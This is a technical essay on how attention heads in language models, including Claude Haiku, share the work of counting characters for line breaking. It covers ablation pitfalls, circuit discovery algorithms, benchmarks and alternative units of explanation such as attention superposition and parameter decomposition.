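Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing the head increases the scaling by 2%, the score becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. The score falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5, and a researcher might credit another head with the 0.29 difference.

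Rushing and Nanda examined this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. Zero ablation increased the scaling on every token, mean ablation on 98.75% of them, and resample ablation on 90.66%. Across several models, they roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

Ahmad and colleagues estimated the share due to rescaling at no more than 4.5% in their experiments. The two results are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues swapped a signal between paired prompts, which doesn't necessarily shorten the vector. Researchers can check for rescaling directly by rerunning the ablation with the scaling factors fixed at their original values. When Gong and colleagues did this, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling was not the main reason these backups appeared.

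### When a later layer refines the estimate

Sequential refinement can make the same damage look smaller or larger. Let c₁ be the estimate after one layer. The next layer adds a correction r, which can depend on c₁ and on other information z:

c₂ = c₁ + r(c₁, z)

Suppose a head in the first layer contributes 3 to c₁, so removing it lowers c₁ by 3. If the later layer closes 80% of the gap between c₁ and z, an independent estimate of the count, the final estimate falls by only 0.6. If the later layer instead adds two-thirds of c₁, its contribution falls by 2 and the final estimate falls by 5.

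Some evidence suggests that Haiku refines its count between the first two layers. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the character count with an R² of 0.93 from the outputs of five layer-0 heads, and 0.97 from 11 heads across the first two layers. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would fall from about 11 characters to about 7.5. The layer-1 heads get some of their curvature from layer 0, so damage to a layer-0 head would probably affect them too. It is unknown whether they would correct the error or make it worse.

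Researchers can separate these effects by holding later outputs at their original values while they remove an early head. In the example, this gives a fall of 3 under both kinds of refinement. But holding the wrong thing fixed can hide the effect. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to match images with labels, a task that it spread over several heads. Cutting only the first layer's direct path to the output lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 98.5%. Accuracy fell to 59.3% when the ablation instead affected the second-layer heads' values, to 57.5% when it affected their keys, and only to 95.4% when it affected their queries. Guessing would give 50%.

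The queries should matter much more for line breaking, because boundary heads receive the character count through them. An experiment that kept those queries fixed could make Haiku's counting heads look useless.

Refinement may be one reason that self-repair exists. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers receive a rough answer and reduce its remaining error. A later head would then do more when an earlier one had done less, without having a special role as a backup. They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed.

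### Removing heads and removing the subspace

Instead of ablating individual heads, researchers can ablate the whole count subspace by replacing the residual stream x with x − Px, where P is the projection onto the subspace. This removes every head's contribution to the count at once, along with anything the embedding and MLPs have written there. In Haiku, this experiment showed that the model uses the count. In the three-head example, the corresponding experiment gives an error of 15 whether the heads share the count additively, duplicate one another or all depend on one another, so it provides no evidence about which components computed the count.

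Removing an entire head can also overstate the effect of losing its count, because the head may write other information that the prediction needs. A more precise experiment removes only the part of the head's output that lies in the count subspace, replacing the output h with h − Ph, where P is the projection onto that subspace. Comparing this with removing the whole head shows how much of the damage comes from losing the count.

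Both subspace experiments depend on choosing the right subspace. A few directions can contain most of the variation in average activations without containing everything a model uses. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fine-tuned a model to break lines more accurately, then looked for the directions at layer 5 behind the improvement. Accuracy improved gradually as the researchers patched in more directions, and 1,024 of them recovered only about 68% of the gain. Fine-tuning may spread its changes across more directions than the original count uses, so this doesn't show that Haiku's six dimensions are too few, but it is a reason to repeat the ablation with larger subspaces.

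### A test sequence

A researcher who suspects that several heads share a count could proceed as follows.

1. Measure every head's direct contribution to the count on one set of texts, separately for each range of counts. Choose the candidate heads from these results, then use new texts for all later steps.
2. Replace each candidate's output with its output from a matched text that has a different count but the same current token and line width. Start with differences of one or two and then increase them. Record the signed change in the estimate and the change in behaviour for each range.
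3. Replace the candidates in groups, using the same matched text for all of them. Eleven heads form 2,047 possible groups, few enough to test exhaustively. With 43 heads there are nearly 9 trillion, so start with the strongest and add the others one by one.
4. Compare each group with many random groups that have the same number of heads in each layer. Layer matching is important because early heads affect more of the network than late ones do.
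5. Repeat the main tests with the normalisation factors fixed, then with the outputs of later heads fixed as well. Differences between the runs show how much of the result comes from rescaling and how much from later heads.
6. After removing the whole group, measure the remaining heads again. If the effects of some have grown, add them to the group and repeat the comparison with random heads.

The long-text counting study matched its random heads by layer. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control for the name movers. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did similar damage at a similar depth. Removing these sets didn't expose the same backups, which suggests that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular rather than to damage in general.

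Step 3 also needs a check for groups that are too large. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads did less damage to the name task than ablating only the 26 heads in its known circuit. Some of the other heads must work against the correct answer, at least once the circuit is gone. If damage stops rising as a group grows, the researcher may have found all the counting heads or started removing heads that oppose them. The signed change in the estimate should help distinguish these cases, since removing an opposing head moves the estimate back towards the true count.

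Among the open models, Gemma-2-9B would be a good place to start, because it predicts most newlines correctly.

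## What circuit discovery finds and misses

The test sequence above begins with a list of candidate heads. In Haiku, researchers can compile that list from direct contributions because they already know which directions encode the count. Automated circuit discovery requires less prior knowledge. A researcher supplies pairs of prompts and a measure of the model's behaviour, and an algorithm searches for the connections that produce that behaviour. Most of these algorithms score one connection at a time, so they are most likely to err when many heads each do part of the computation.

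### Three kinds of search

The algorithms treat the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects one component to a later one that takes its output as input. Each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can cut a single edge by replacing one term in that sum. The replacement usually comes from a corrupted prompt, a near-copy of the original with a different correct answer. For the aluminum example, the corrupted prompt could be the same passage wrapped at 60 characters, which leaves room for the word.

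Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) is a greedy search. Chen and colleagues give its steps:

1. Start with the full graph and work backwards from the output.
2. Cut one edge and measure how far the output moves from the full model's output.
3. If the distance grows by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge cut. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat until every edge has had its turn.

Once ACDC cuts an edge, that edge stays cut for the rest of the search, so the result can depend on the order in which ACDC tests edges. The search is also slow because ACDC runs the model separately for each edge.

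Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges without cutting any. If L is the measure of behaviour, x is an activation on the original prompt and x̃ is the same activation on the corrupted prompt, then

effect ≈ (x̃ − x) · ∂L/∂x

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes this as the change in the sender's output multiplied by the receiver's sensitivity. The highest-scoring edges form the circuit. The estimate assumes a straight-line response, so a more accurate variant, EAP-IG, combines gradients from several points between the two prompts.

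Other methods learn a mask. They give each edge an adjustable value between 0 (cut) and 1 (intact), then train all the values together while the model's weights stay fixed. Training minimises

distance from the full model's output + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The λ term is a sparsity penalty, which makes each edge costly to keep. After training, the edges with high values form the circuit.

### How researchers judge a circuit

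To measure faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the gap m between the scores of the right and wrong answers:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

The empty circuit has every component ablated. If the gap is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. Sparsity is the share of the model's edges that the circuit leaves out, or 1 − |C|/|G| for a circuit C in a graph G.

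Circuit completeness has two definitions in the literature. The original comes from the study that mapped GPT-2 small's name circuit. It requires the circuit and the model to agree even after researchers remove the same part K from both. If D is the distance between two outputs, then

incompleteness = D(C without K, G without K), for any K in C

Suppose either of two heads is enough for a task, and the circuit contains only one of them. The circuit is perfectly faithful, but removing that head from both the circuit and the model makes only the circuit fail, which shows that the circuit is missing the backup head.

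A circuit of 100 edges has more than 10³⁰ possible choices of K, so researchers can only test a sample of them. Chen and colleagues instead remove the whole circuit from the model and measure the damage, D(G without C, G), as in several earlier papers. This takes much less computation but is a weaker test. If three heads are jointly necessary, a circuit containing only one of them still passes, because removing that one does as much damage as removing all three.

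When heads share a count additively, the original test gives no information beyond faithfulness. If the circuit omits heads that supply 0.3 of an effect, the circuit and the model differ by 0.3 whatever researchers remove from both. Faithfulness should therefore reveal missing contributors to a count if it is measured strictly, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that it often isn't. A common procedure restores all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. Under this procedure, the core edges that ACDC found across inputs had accuracies of 0.51 to 0.99. With only the selected edges intact, their accuracies were 0.12 to 0.62.

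### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues explain incomplete circuits by sorting edges into AND, OR and ADDER gates. Edges in an AND gate are jointly necessary, those in an OR gate are redundant, and those in an ADDER gate each add part of the effect. In their toy model, two heads feed one later component. Each head contributes 1 to the component's input x, except in the ADDER gate, where one contributes 1 and the other 1.5. The AND gate computes ReLU(x − 1), the OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and the ADDER gate computes ReLU(x), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

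| Heads intact | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 1 or 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most discovery methods use noising, which starts from a clean run and corrupts one of the two heads. This changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but not the OR gate. Denoising starts from a run with both heads corrupted and restores one. This changes the output of the OR and ADDER gates but not the AND gate, because the other head is still corrupted.

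With noising, all three kinds of search miss at least one edge of an OR gate. ACDC removes one of the two edges because doing so has no effect, then keeps the other because it is now the only support. EAP finds neither edge, because when both heads are intact, x is 2, where the OR gate's response is flat and both gradients are zero. A learned mask keeps one edge because faithfulness requires it and drops the other because that lowers the sparsity penalty. Which edge remains depends on the search order in ACDC and on the starting values in a learned mask.

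To fix this, the researchers run each method in both directions, noising and denoising. Edges that only noising finds are AND edges, edges that only denoising finds are OR edges, and edges that both find are ADDER edges. To build a single circuit, the combined version of ACDC adds the two changes in distance before applying the threshold, and the combined EAP adds the two gradient estimates. For masks, the researchers train the two versions separately and average them, because the gradients can interfere when both goals are trained at once.

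The labels depend on how many edges each direction keeps. If noising keeps 140 and denoising only 60, many additive edges will be missing from the smaller set and will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore aim for equal sizes. But if the sizes are exactly equal, the numbers of edges labeled AND and OR must also be equal, regardless of the model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes another complication: patching a later edge can overwrite the effect of patching an earlier one on the same path. Their joint effect is then smaller than the sum of their separate effects, as in an AND gate, even though the two edges feed different components.

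Chen and colleagues tested the combined approach on GPT-2 small with three tasks, keeping between 100 and 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing noising-only circuits of the same size, especially for EAP. Faithfulness was about the same for ACDC and masks but improved for EAP. The circuits also varied less between random seeds. With 1,000 edges on the name task, combining the two directions reduced the average difference between two circuits by about 22 edges for ACDC, 90 for masks and 5 for EAP. These results support the account of OR gates, and so does the finding that OR gates in the name circuit mostly join heads with the same function.

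The reported proportions of gate types reflect the search method as much as the model. In the same model, ACDC found nearly equal numbers of edges of each type, EAP found comparatively few OR edges, and masks found mostly ADDER edges. ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output.

### An effect split among 40 heads

Chen and colleagues say that noising and denoising should each recover ADDER gates in full. However, their definition of these gates assumes that each sender contributes significantly. Heads that contribute 1 and 1.5 meet this condition, but the heads that share a count may not.

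Suppose 40 heads contribute equally to an effect of 1.0, and the search keeps only heads with an effect of at least 0.05. Each head supplies 0.025. Corrupting one lowers the effect from 1 to 0.975, and restoring one in a corrupted run raises it from 0 to 0.025. Both changes are below the threshold, so neither direction finds any of the 40 heads. (The combined ACDC adds the two changes, which puts each head exactly at 0.05. With 50 heads the sum would be 0.04, and the search would miss them all.)

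Greedy search can remove all 40 heads without any single removal appearing important. If the search measures the lost effect directly, each cut adds 0.025 until the whole effect is gone. ACDC's usual measure, KL divergence, grows roughly with the square of a small change. If the divergence equals the square of the total lost effect, the first cut adds 0.0006 and the fortieth adds 0.049, so a threshold of 0.05 still removes every head. With a threshold of 0.03, the search cuts 24 heads and keeps the other 16, because cutting one more would add 0.031. Which 16 it keeps depends only on the search order.

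A sparsity penalty has a similar result. With λ = 0.03, keeping all 40 heads adds a penalty of 1.2, while cutting them all loses an effect of only 1.0, so the best mask cuts every head. If one head supplied the whole effect, keeping it would add a penalty of just 0.03, so the best mask would keep it. With the squared distance, the best mask keeps any 16 of the 40 heads. Chen and colleagues see a related problem in learned masks, which they think suppress edges that carry only part of a gate's effect.

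A lower threshold would recover the 40 heads, but it would also include heads that pass only because of noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) shows that importance scores vary between inputs even when researchers measure them exactly. When researchers average the scores over a limited dataset and then apply a selection rule, small fluctuations can produce different circuits. If 40 heads have the same true effect, noise alone determines their order in any ranking.

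The number 40 is deliberately unfavourable. If Haiku's 11 counting heads shared an effect equally, each would supply about 0.09 and pass the threshold. But a search over edges divides the effect further. If three boundary heads each read a third of what a counting head supplies, each edge carries only 0.03, which is below the threshold. The list of 43 heads for counting dots also used a cutoff of 0.05, so it may omit smaller contributors.

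Edges that matter together but not individually also occur in real models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares circuits in ordinary models with those in models trained further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. On the name task, across eight models, the median share of edges that mattered individually was 0% before this training and 15% after it. Yet cutting the whole concentrated circuit lowered accuracy to 0.52, whereas accuracy was 0.98 after cutting the same number of random edges. This pattern could arise because each edge contributes a small amount or because the edges back each other up.

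### How attribution graphs led to Haiku's count

Gurnee and colleagues used features instead of heads as the nodes of their attribution graph. They took these features from a dictionary of 10 million that they trained on Haiku's activations. Features read the residual stream, which already sums the heads' outputs, so a count can appear as a few strong features even if many heads helped compute it.

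On the aluminum prompt, two such features were active at the last word, "called". One responded to character counts of about 35 to 55 and the other to about 45 to 65. The team then averaged each feature's activity at every count and found ten whose activity rose and fell smoothly along the line. Their overlap suggested that they were dividing up a continuous curve.

In their earlier attempt with probes and patching, the researchers looked for the wrong quantities and began with one-dimensional regressions. They also didn't expect Haiku to represent the line width only on newline tokens. The graph provided better candidates but did not explain them. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines, and their differences became clear only when the team tested them on text wrapped at known widths.

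Standard attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed at their values from the prompt, which makes a head's output linear in the vectors it attends to. The graph can then divide credit for that output exactly among earlier features, but it can't show why the head attended where it did.

A graph with fixed attention leaves out much of the counting mechanism. The early heads track position by how much they attend to the previous newline. If that attention falls from 0.6 to 0.3 between two tokens, the graph shows a weaker contribution from the newline but not what weakened it. The graph misses even more for boundary heads, which compare count and width in the attention score itself. It can link the newline to a boundary feature without linking the current count to that feature, even though changing the count would change where the head attends.

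Gurnee and colleagues filled this gap with QK attributions, which break an attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σₐ Σᵦ (query part of feature a) · (key part of feature b)

For a boundary head, the strongest key feature represented a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, and the strongest query feature represented a current count of 35 to 50. These features led the team to the comparison and then to the rotation of the count manifold. They measured the counting heads' direct contributions separately. They also published attribution graphs for a line-breaking prompt in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, which outside researchers could use to start the same kind of search.

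### Benchmarks and methods that score groups

Mueller and colleagues compare discovery methods on four models and four tasks, which include arithmetic and the name task but not counting. Their benchmark summarizes faithfulness over many circuit sizes with two scores. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so zero is best.

Measuring every edge's effect exactly didn't always beat estimating it with gradients. On the name task, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching was worse than chance at telling circuit edges from others, with an AUROC of 0.28. One possible reason is that the researchers used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. Another is that single-edge effects may poorly predict what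 happens when many edges are ablated together. However, a mask method that considers many edges at once didn't score best either.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which three teams entered the circuit-discovery track. One team averaged the scores of several methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2 small. A value above 1 means the circuits tend to favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. That can happen when a circuit leaves out components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer, so CMD is the better measure for studying how the model itself counts.

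Another team resampled the data and discarded edges whose scores changed sign. This helped produce some of the best CMD results, but it could discard weak contributors. If a head's true effect is 0.025 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the estimated effect will have the wrong sign in about one resample in ten.

More recent methods score groups of heads directly. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduces JuntaLearner, which gives every head an adjustable inclusion score. It draws sets of heads according to these scores, corrupts each set together, and raises the scores of heads in sets that do more damage. The sets start large and shrink during training. The method can also hold later heads at their original values to block compensation. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, the backup heads initially had a larger effect than the main name movers (0.74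 versus 0.14). Blocking compensation reversed the order, with effects of 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

Shrinking sets worked better than training on single heads, but the advantage over exact single-head patching was small. Across 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner with one setting per model averaged 0.65 for the damage done by removing its circuits, compared with 0.64 for exact patching. Average faithfulness was 0.59 for both. The clearest gain was in speed on Llama-3.1-8B, where training took at most 16 minutes and exact patching took 97.

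Group scores are more useful for finding redundant heads than for finding heads with small additive effects. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in GPT-2 small and found that some heads seemed unimportant when patched alone but contributed substantially in pairs. Gong and colleagues reduced the incompleteness of the name circuit from 0.47 to 0.24 by adding heads whose effects grew when the name movers were removed. But if 40 heads are purely additive and each adds 0.025, removing some doesn't change the effects of the others, so a search for growing effects would rank them no higher than irrelevant heads.

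Scores that reward small circuits can also give a correct ranking of heads a low score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the damage from removing the top 1 to 25 heads, giving the smallest circuits the most weight. A perfect ranking scores 1 if one head supplies the whole effect, but even a perfect ranking scores below 0.2 if 40 heads share the effect equally. A low score may therefore mean that the work is spread across many heads rather than that the search failed.

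Models with a known circuit would allow a fairer comparison of discovery methods. Researchers could train small models to count, vary the number of heads that share the count from 1 to 40 across them, and record the number at which each method starts to miss heads. They could score each method by how many of the true heads it finds, without rewarding shorter lists.

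## Whether the attention head is the right unit of explanation

A computation can look scattered because the model has divided it among several heads, or because the head is the wrong unit to count. The numbers given so far, from Haiku's 11 counting heads to the 43 heads for counting dots, are all based on treating the head as the natural unit. Each head has its own attention pattern, but the heads in a layer add their outputs together, and that addition works whether or not each head does a single job.

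### Two operations in the same two heads

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a model can spread one attention operation over several heads, and that one head can hold parts of several operations. Suppose a layer has to fetch the line width from the previous newline and the length of the previous token. The obvious arrangement is one head for each, with OV matrices N for the newline and P for the previous token. These two heads would give exactly the same result:

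| | Attention to the newline | Attention to the previous token | OV matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 N − 0.5 P |
| Head 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 P − 0.5 N |

In total, the heads transform the newline's vector by

0.75 (1.5 N − 0.5 P) + 0.25 (1.5 P − 0.5 N) = N

and, by the same arithmetic, they transform the previous token's vector by P. Later layers can't tell this pair from two dedicated heads, but a researcher who ablates head 1 will see a confusing result. The line width disappears, and the token length also changes, because head 2 now applies part of the wrong matrix to each token with nothing to cancel it.

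With two operations and two heads, the mixing is only an inconvenient way to divide the work. Cramming more operations than heads into a layer causes interference, as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) showed with a toy model. The researchers generated five operations, each with an attention pattern Aₖ and an OV matrix Wₖ, and trained a model to reproduce their combined effect with only two heads. The model learned a matrix M, with two rows and five columns, that mixed the five patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two. The heads' total output then contains every pairing of a pattern with an OV matrix, weighted by

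(MᵀM)ₖₗ for pattern Aₖ and matrix Wₗ

A perfect copy would need a weight of 1 where k = l and 0 elsewhere. That is impossible, because MᵀM has rank 2 at most and the five-by-five identity matrix has rank 5. The leftover pairings, where k ≠ l, cause little error if most of them produce nothing, which may be why the team saw superposition when the OV matrices were sparse but tended not to when they were dense. However, the toy model received the attention patterns ready-made and could mix them freely, so the experiment doesn't test whether real heads could form such patterns.

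*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a LessWrong post, describes a one-layer model that forms its own superposition. Its two heads attend to different tokens and solve the task perfectly by combining outputs that interfere with each other. According to a comment on the post, an earlier Anthropic toy task had seemed to need superposition but turned out to divide naturally between two heads. Work that looks spread across heads may therefore just be divided between them in a way the researchers haven't thought of.

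Singh and colleagues also found some evidence in a trained network, an image-labelling transformer that learned labels for 12,800 classes with only eight heads per layer. Its second-layer heads behave alike on average but differ on individual inputs, and they never learn to attend perfectly to the correct label. The researchers suspect that the heads store the associations in superposition, though they call their evidence preliminary.

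Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tested the idea on an 18-layer transformer. They trained a replacement for an attention layer with 100,000 features, each of which could move information along any weighted mix of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. A less flexible replacement usually fits worse whatever the original model does, so the stronger evidence is that the restricted features also became harder to interpret and more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. The team considers the comparison moderate evidence for attention superposition.

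Some evidence suggests that attention features extend across layers. One dictionary of features trained on layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries. If such features are common, a method that decomposes one layer at a time would split some operations in two. These could include counting, since Haiku builds its count over at least two layers.

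### Replacing heads with thousands of small units

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced attention layers with many small units that work like simplified heads. At each token, a unit does the following:

1. It computes attention weights over the available tokens from queries and keys, as an ordinary head does.
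2. It reads a single number from each of those tokens and takes the weighted average, z.
3. It writes z times one fixed direction to the residual stream, provided that z is among the largest values in the layer. Otherwise it writes nothing.

Researchers trained units to reproduce the output of the original attention layer. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of each layer, and 64 of them are active at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads of each layer, and 128 are active at each token.

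The units reproduce the layer's output well but not exactly, leaving about 11% of its variance unexplained in a comparison of training settings. That figure is a weak measure of performance on a narrow task like counting, because a count occupies only a few directions. A replacement could lose most of the count and still explain 89% of the variance. Most of the units never become active. Groups of units share the same query and key weights (64 to a group in Pythia), so the units aren't fully independent.

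For each unit, the team calculated how much each original head contributed, then counted the fewest heads needed to supply more than 90% of the unit. The paper's main text reports that about 25% of the units are spread across several heads. In the appendix's breakdown for Pythia-160M, about half the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. That means about half are spread across several heads, and 25% is the share that needs at least three. The paper doesn't explain why the two figures differ.

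These shares also depend on the 90% cutoff. A unit that gets 89% of its output from one head and 2% from another counts as spread over two. Some cases are much clearer. For example, one unit predicts "you" when the preceding words have appeared before, and it draws almost equally on two heads in the same layer, both of which help the model continue repeated text.

Information about a number can still be spread across several units when those units are smaller than attention heads. When Llama-3.1-8B is given "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more units identify 62 in the same way.

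The method would also split Haiku's count by design, because each unit can write in only one direction and a curve that spans six dimensions would need at least six units. A larger number of units would therefore not be evidence that the original heads had split the counting.

### Splitting up the weights

In the second approach, researchers decompose the model's weights instead of imitating its outputs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

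W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in the input (v) and writes in one direction (u). A separate network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each token. Training favours decompositions in which few subcomponents matter at a time and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output, including the combinations most likely to change it. This is stricter than requiring only that all the unimportant ones can be removed together, because two subcomponents that cancel each other out could meet that requirement even though removing just one of them would change the output.

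The model is small, with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 matter at any one token. How well it reproduces the model depends on how much the researchers remove:

| What they keep | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
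| The important ones, with the rest reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| The important ones only | 2.94–3.02 | 8.0–11.8% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss. With only the important subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as it did a tenth of the way through training. The decomposition therefore captures much of the model's behaviour, but it could be missing skills that the model refined later. The decomposition is also fragile under stronger attack. When the researchers searched for the most harmful removals using 160 optimisation steps instead of 20, the divergence from the original model's predictions rose from about 0.8 to 25.

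The query matrices of all six heads are stacked into one large matrix, and so are the key matrices, so a single subcomponent can affect every head. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, most query and key subcomponents have some weight in every head, and none is confined to a single head. They call this only indirect evidence of distributed computation, and they are right to be cautious, since even a direction chosen at random would have some weight in every head.

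Their ablations provide much better evidence. Like many language models, this one has a head that attends mainly to the previous token. Other heads in the layer also attend to it, but less strongly. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on nearly every token, favour recent tokens in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating other query subcomponents had almost no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this, together with their analysis of single prompts, strong evidence that the heads share the operation. The heads seem to read mostly different information from those tokens, so they are probably not just copies of one another, although the team calls that evidence weak.

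The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, newlines and some common connecting words. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary by head. For example, two heads attend a few tokens back, while another can attend much further back. So one operation extends over several heads, and the main previous-token head takes part in at least two operations.

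The head is sometimes a reasonable unit. One pair of subcomponents, which links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", works mainly through one head, with a small contribution from a second and almost none from the others. Bushnaq and colleagues also reserve the word "superposition" for layers that carry out more operations than they have heads, so they don't apply it to every shared operation. That condition may not hold here.

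### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues also describe Haiku's character count without referring to attention heads. They describe it either as the activity of the ten count features or as a position on the curve in six dimensions. Each feature responds to a range of counts, and the ranges get wider further along the line. The two descriptions agree closely. For most counts, two or three neighbouring features are active, and combining their directions reproduces the curve with only slight kinks.

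Features and curves can also both describe how a boundary head compares the character count with the line width. If ten features represented each quantity, a full description would need a table of 100 interactions between features. In the description with curves, the head just shifts one curve along the other by a fixed amount. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the extra complexity of explaining one simple structure as many fragments, even when every fragment is accurate.

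Researchers can describe a computation geometrically when they already know which quantity to look for and can label each token with its value. The team could do that for the character count, line width, characters remaining and token length. They had no such quantity for the steps that lead the model to plan the word "aluminum", so they described those steps only with features. A flat geometric boundary explains much of the final decision to break the line, but the team thinks there must be more to how the model handles words of several tokens.

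Even for the count, the team needed the features to find the curve, and they know of no general method for finding such curves automatically. Researchers would also need interventions to confirm that a curve matters, as with the arches in the open models.

Dictionaries of different sizes contained count features with very similar ranges, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that this way of dividing the curve is in some sense canonical. They also found some splitting. Three features respond to counts of about 20 to 45, but one is active at every line width, another responds more strongly on wide lines, and the third responds more strongly near the end of the line. The curve loses these distinctions because it averages over lines of all widths, so part of its simplicity may come from leaving out information the model uses.

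### What this means for the counting heads

The division of counting among Haiku's heads seems to be real, rather than a result of choosing the wrong unit of explanation. Each counting head keeps attending to the previous newline for a different number of tokens. A single head couldn't do the work of several, because it has only one attention pattern at each token. Work by He and colleagues provides some more general support for treating the head as a unit of attention. Their replacement for an attention layer became much less accurate when it had fewer independent sets of query and key weights than the original layer had heads.

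The label "counting head" may still be too narrow, because these heads may have a more general role than counting characters, such as finding the point from which to measure. Gurnee and colleagues looked for other uses of the heads involved in counting and found that some attend to the string "@@" instead of the previous newline. In files that record changes to source code, this string marks a point from which a line count might sensibly start. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, those heads attended to it and the newline prediction broke down. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect, and the few that were very disruptive were mostly code symbols or delimiters.

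The sum of the heads' outputs is much easier to describe than the heads themselves. Describing all 11 heads requires a separate schedule and output for each, while their sum is a position on a curve. A description of the sum is enough to predict what happens when the count changes from 42 to 44, but a researcher needs the head-by-head description to predict what happens when one head is missing.

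Parameter decomposition might reveal a simpler description of how the heads produce the count. The counting heads could all share one operation, "attend to the last newline", and differ only in how far along the line they keep doing so. Bushnaq and colleagues' model would be a good place to test this, because one of its key subcomponents responds only to newlines and the ends of documents. The model may also have learned to break lines, since it is about the size of the smallest Pythia model, for which an earlier study identified line breaking as one of 400 distinct skills, and both models trained on text from the Pile. Researchers could give the model text wrapped at known widths, check that it predicts the newlines and then ablate the newline subcomponent. If several heads stopped tracking line position together, the shared operation would be a better unit of explanation than any one of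 those heads. If only one head did, the heads would be using separate operations to attend to the newline.

In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the three countdown heads that Dunefsky and colleagues identified share one key-value head, so they count as three heads by queries but one by keys and values. The choice of unit also changes what an ablation removes. Zeroing the output of one countdown head leaves the other two intact, while zeroing the shared values disables all three, along with the five other heads in their group.

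## What a claim of a complete mechanism would require

Whether researchers describe a computation in terms of heads, features or curves, they still have to say how much of the behaviour the description explains. The statement "these 11 heads count the characters" could mean any of four things:

- Contribution: changing these heads changes the behaviour.
- Sufficiency: these heads can produce the behaviour when everything else is ablated.
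- Necessity: the behaviour fails without these heads.
- Completeness: nothing else in the model matters to the behaviour.

Claims further down the list are generally harder to establish, although neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. If two heads are interchangeable, each is sufficient but not necessary.

### Testing each claim when contributions are small

It is hard to show even that a weak head contributes. Suppose ablating a head lowers the probability of a newline by 0.02 on average, and the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. A researcher needs about 1,800 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. But testing 1,000 irrelevant heads at that level would produce about 50 false positives, several times the number of counting heads reported in Haiku. Correcting for 1,000 tests raises the number of prompts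 needed to about 5,400.

To show sufficiency, the researcher has to say how much of the behaviour must survive. In Haiku, a good test would keep what the 11 heads write to the count subspace, replace everything else written there with its average, and check the newline predictions at every line width.

A group of attention heads can be necessary even if no single head in it is. When many heads each contribute a little, the model may still break every line correctly after losing any one of them.

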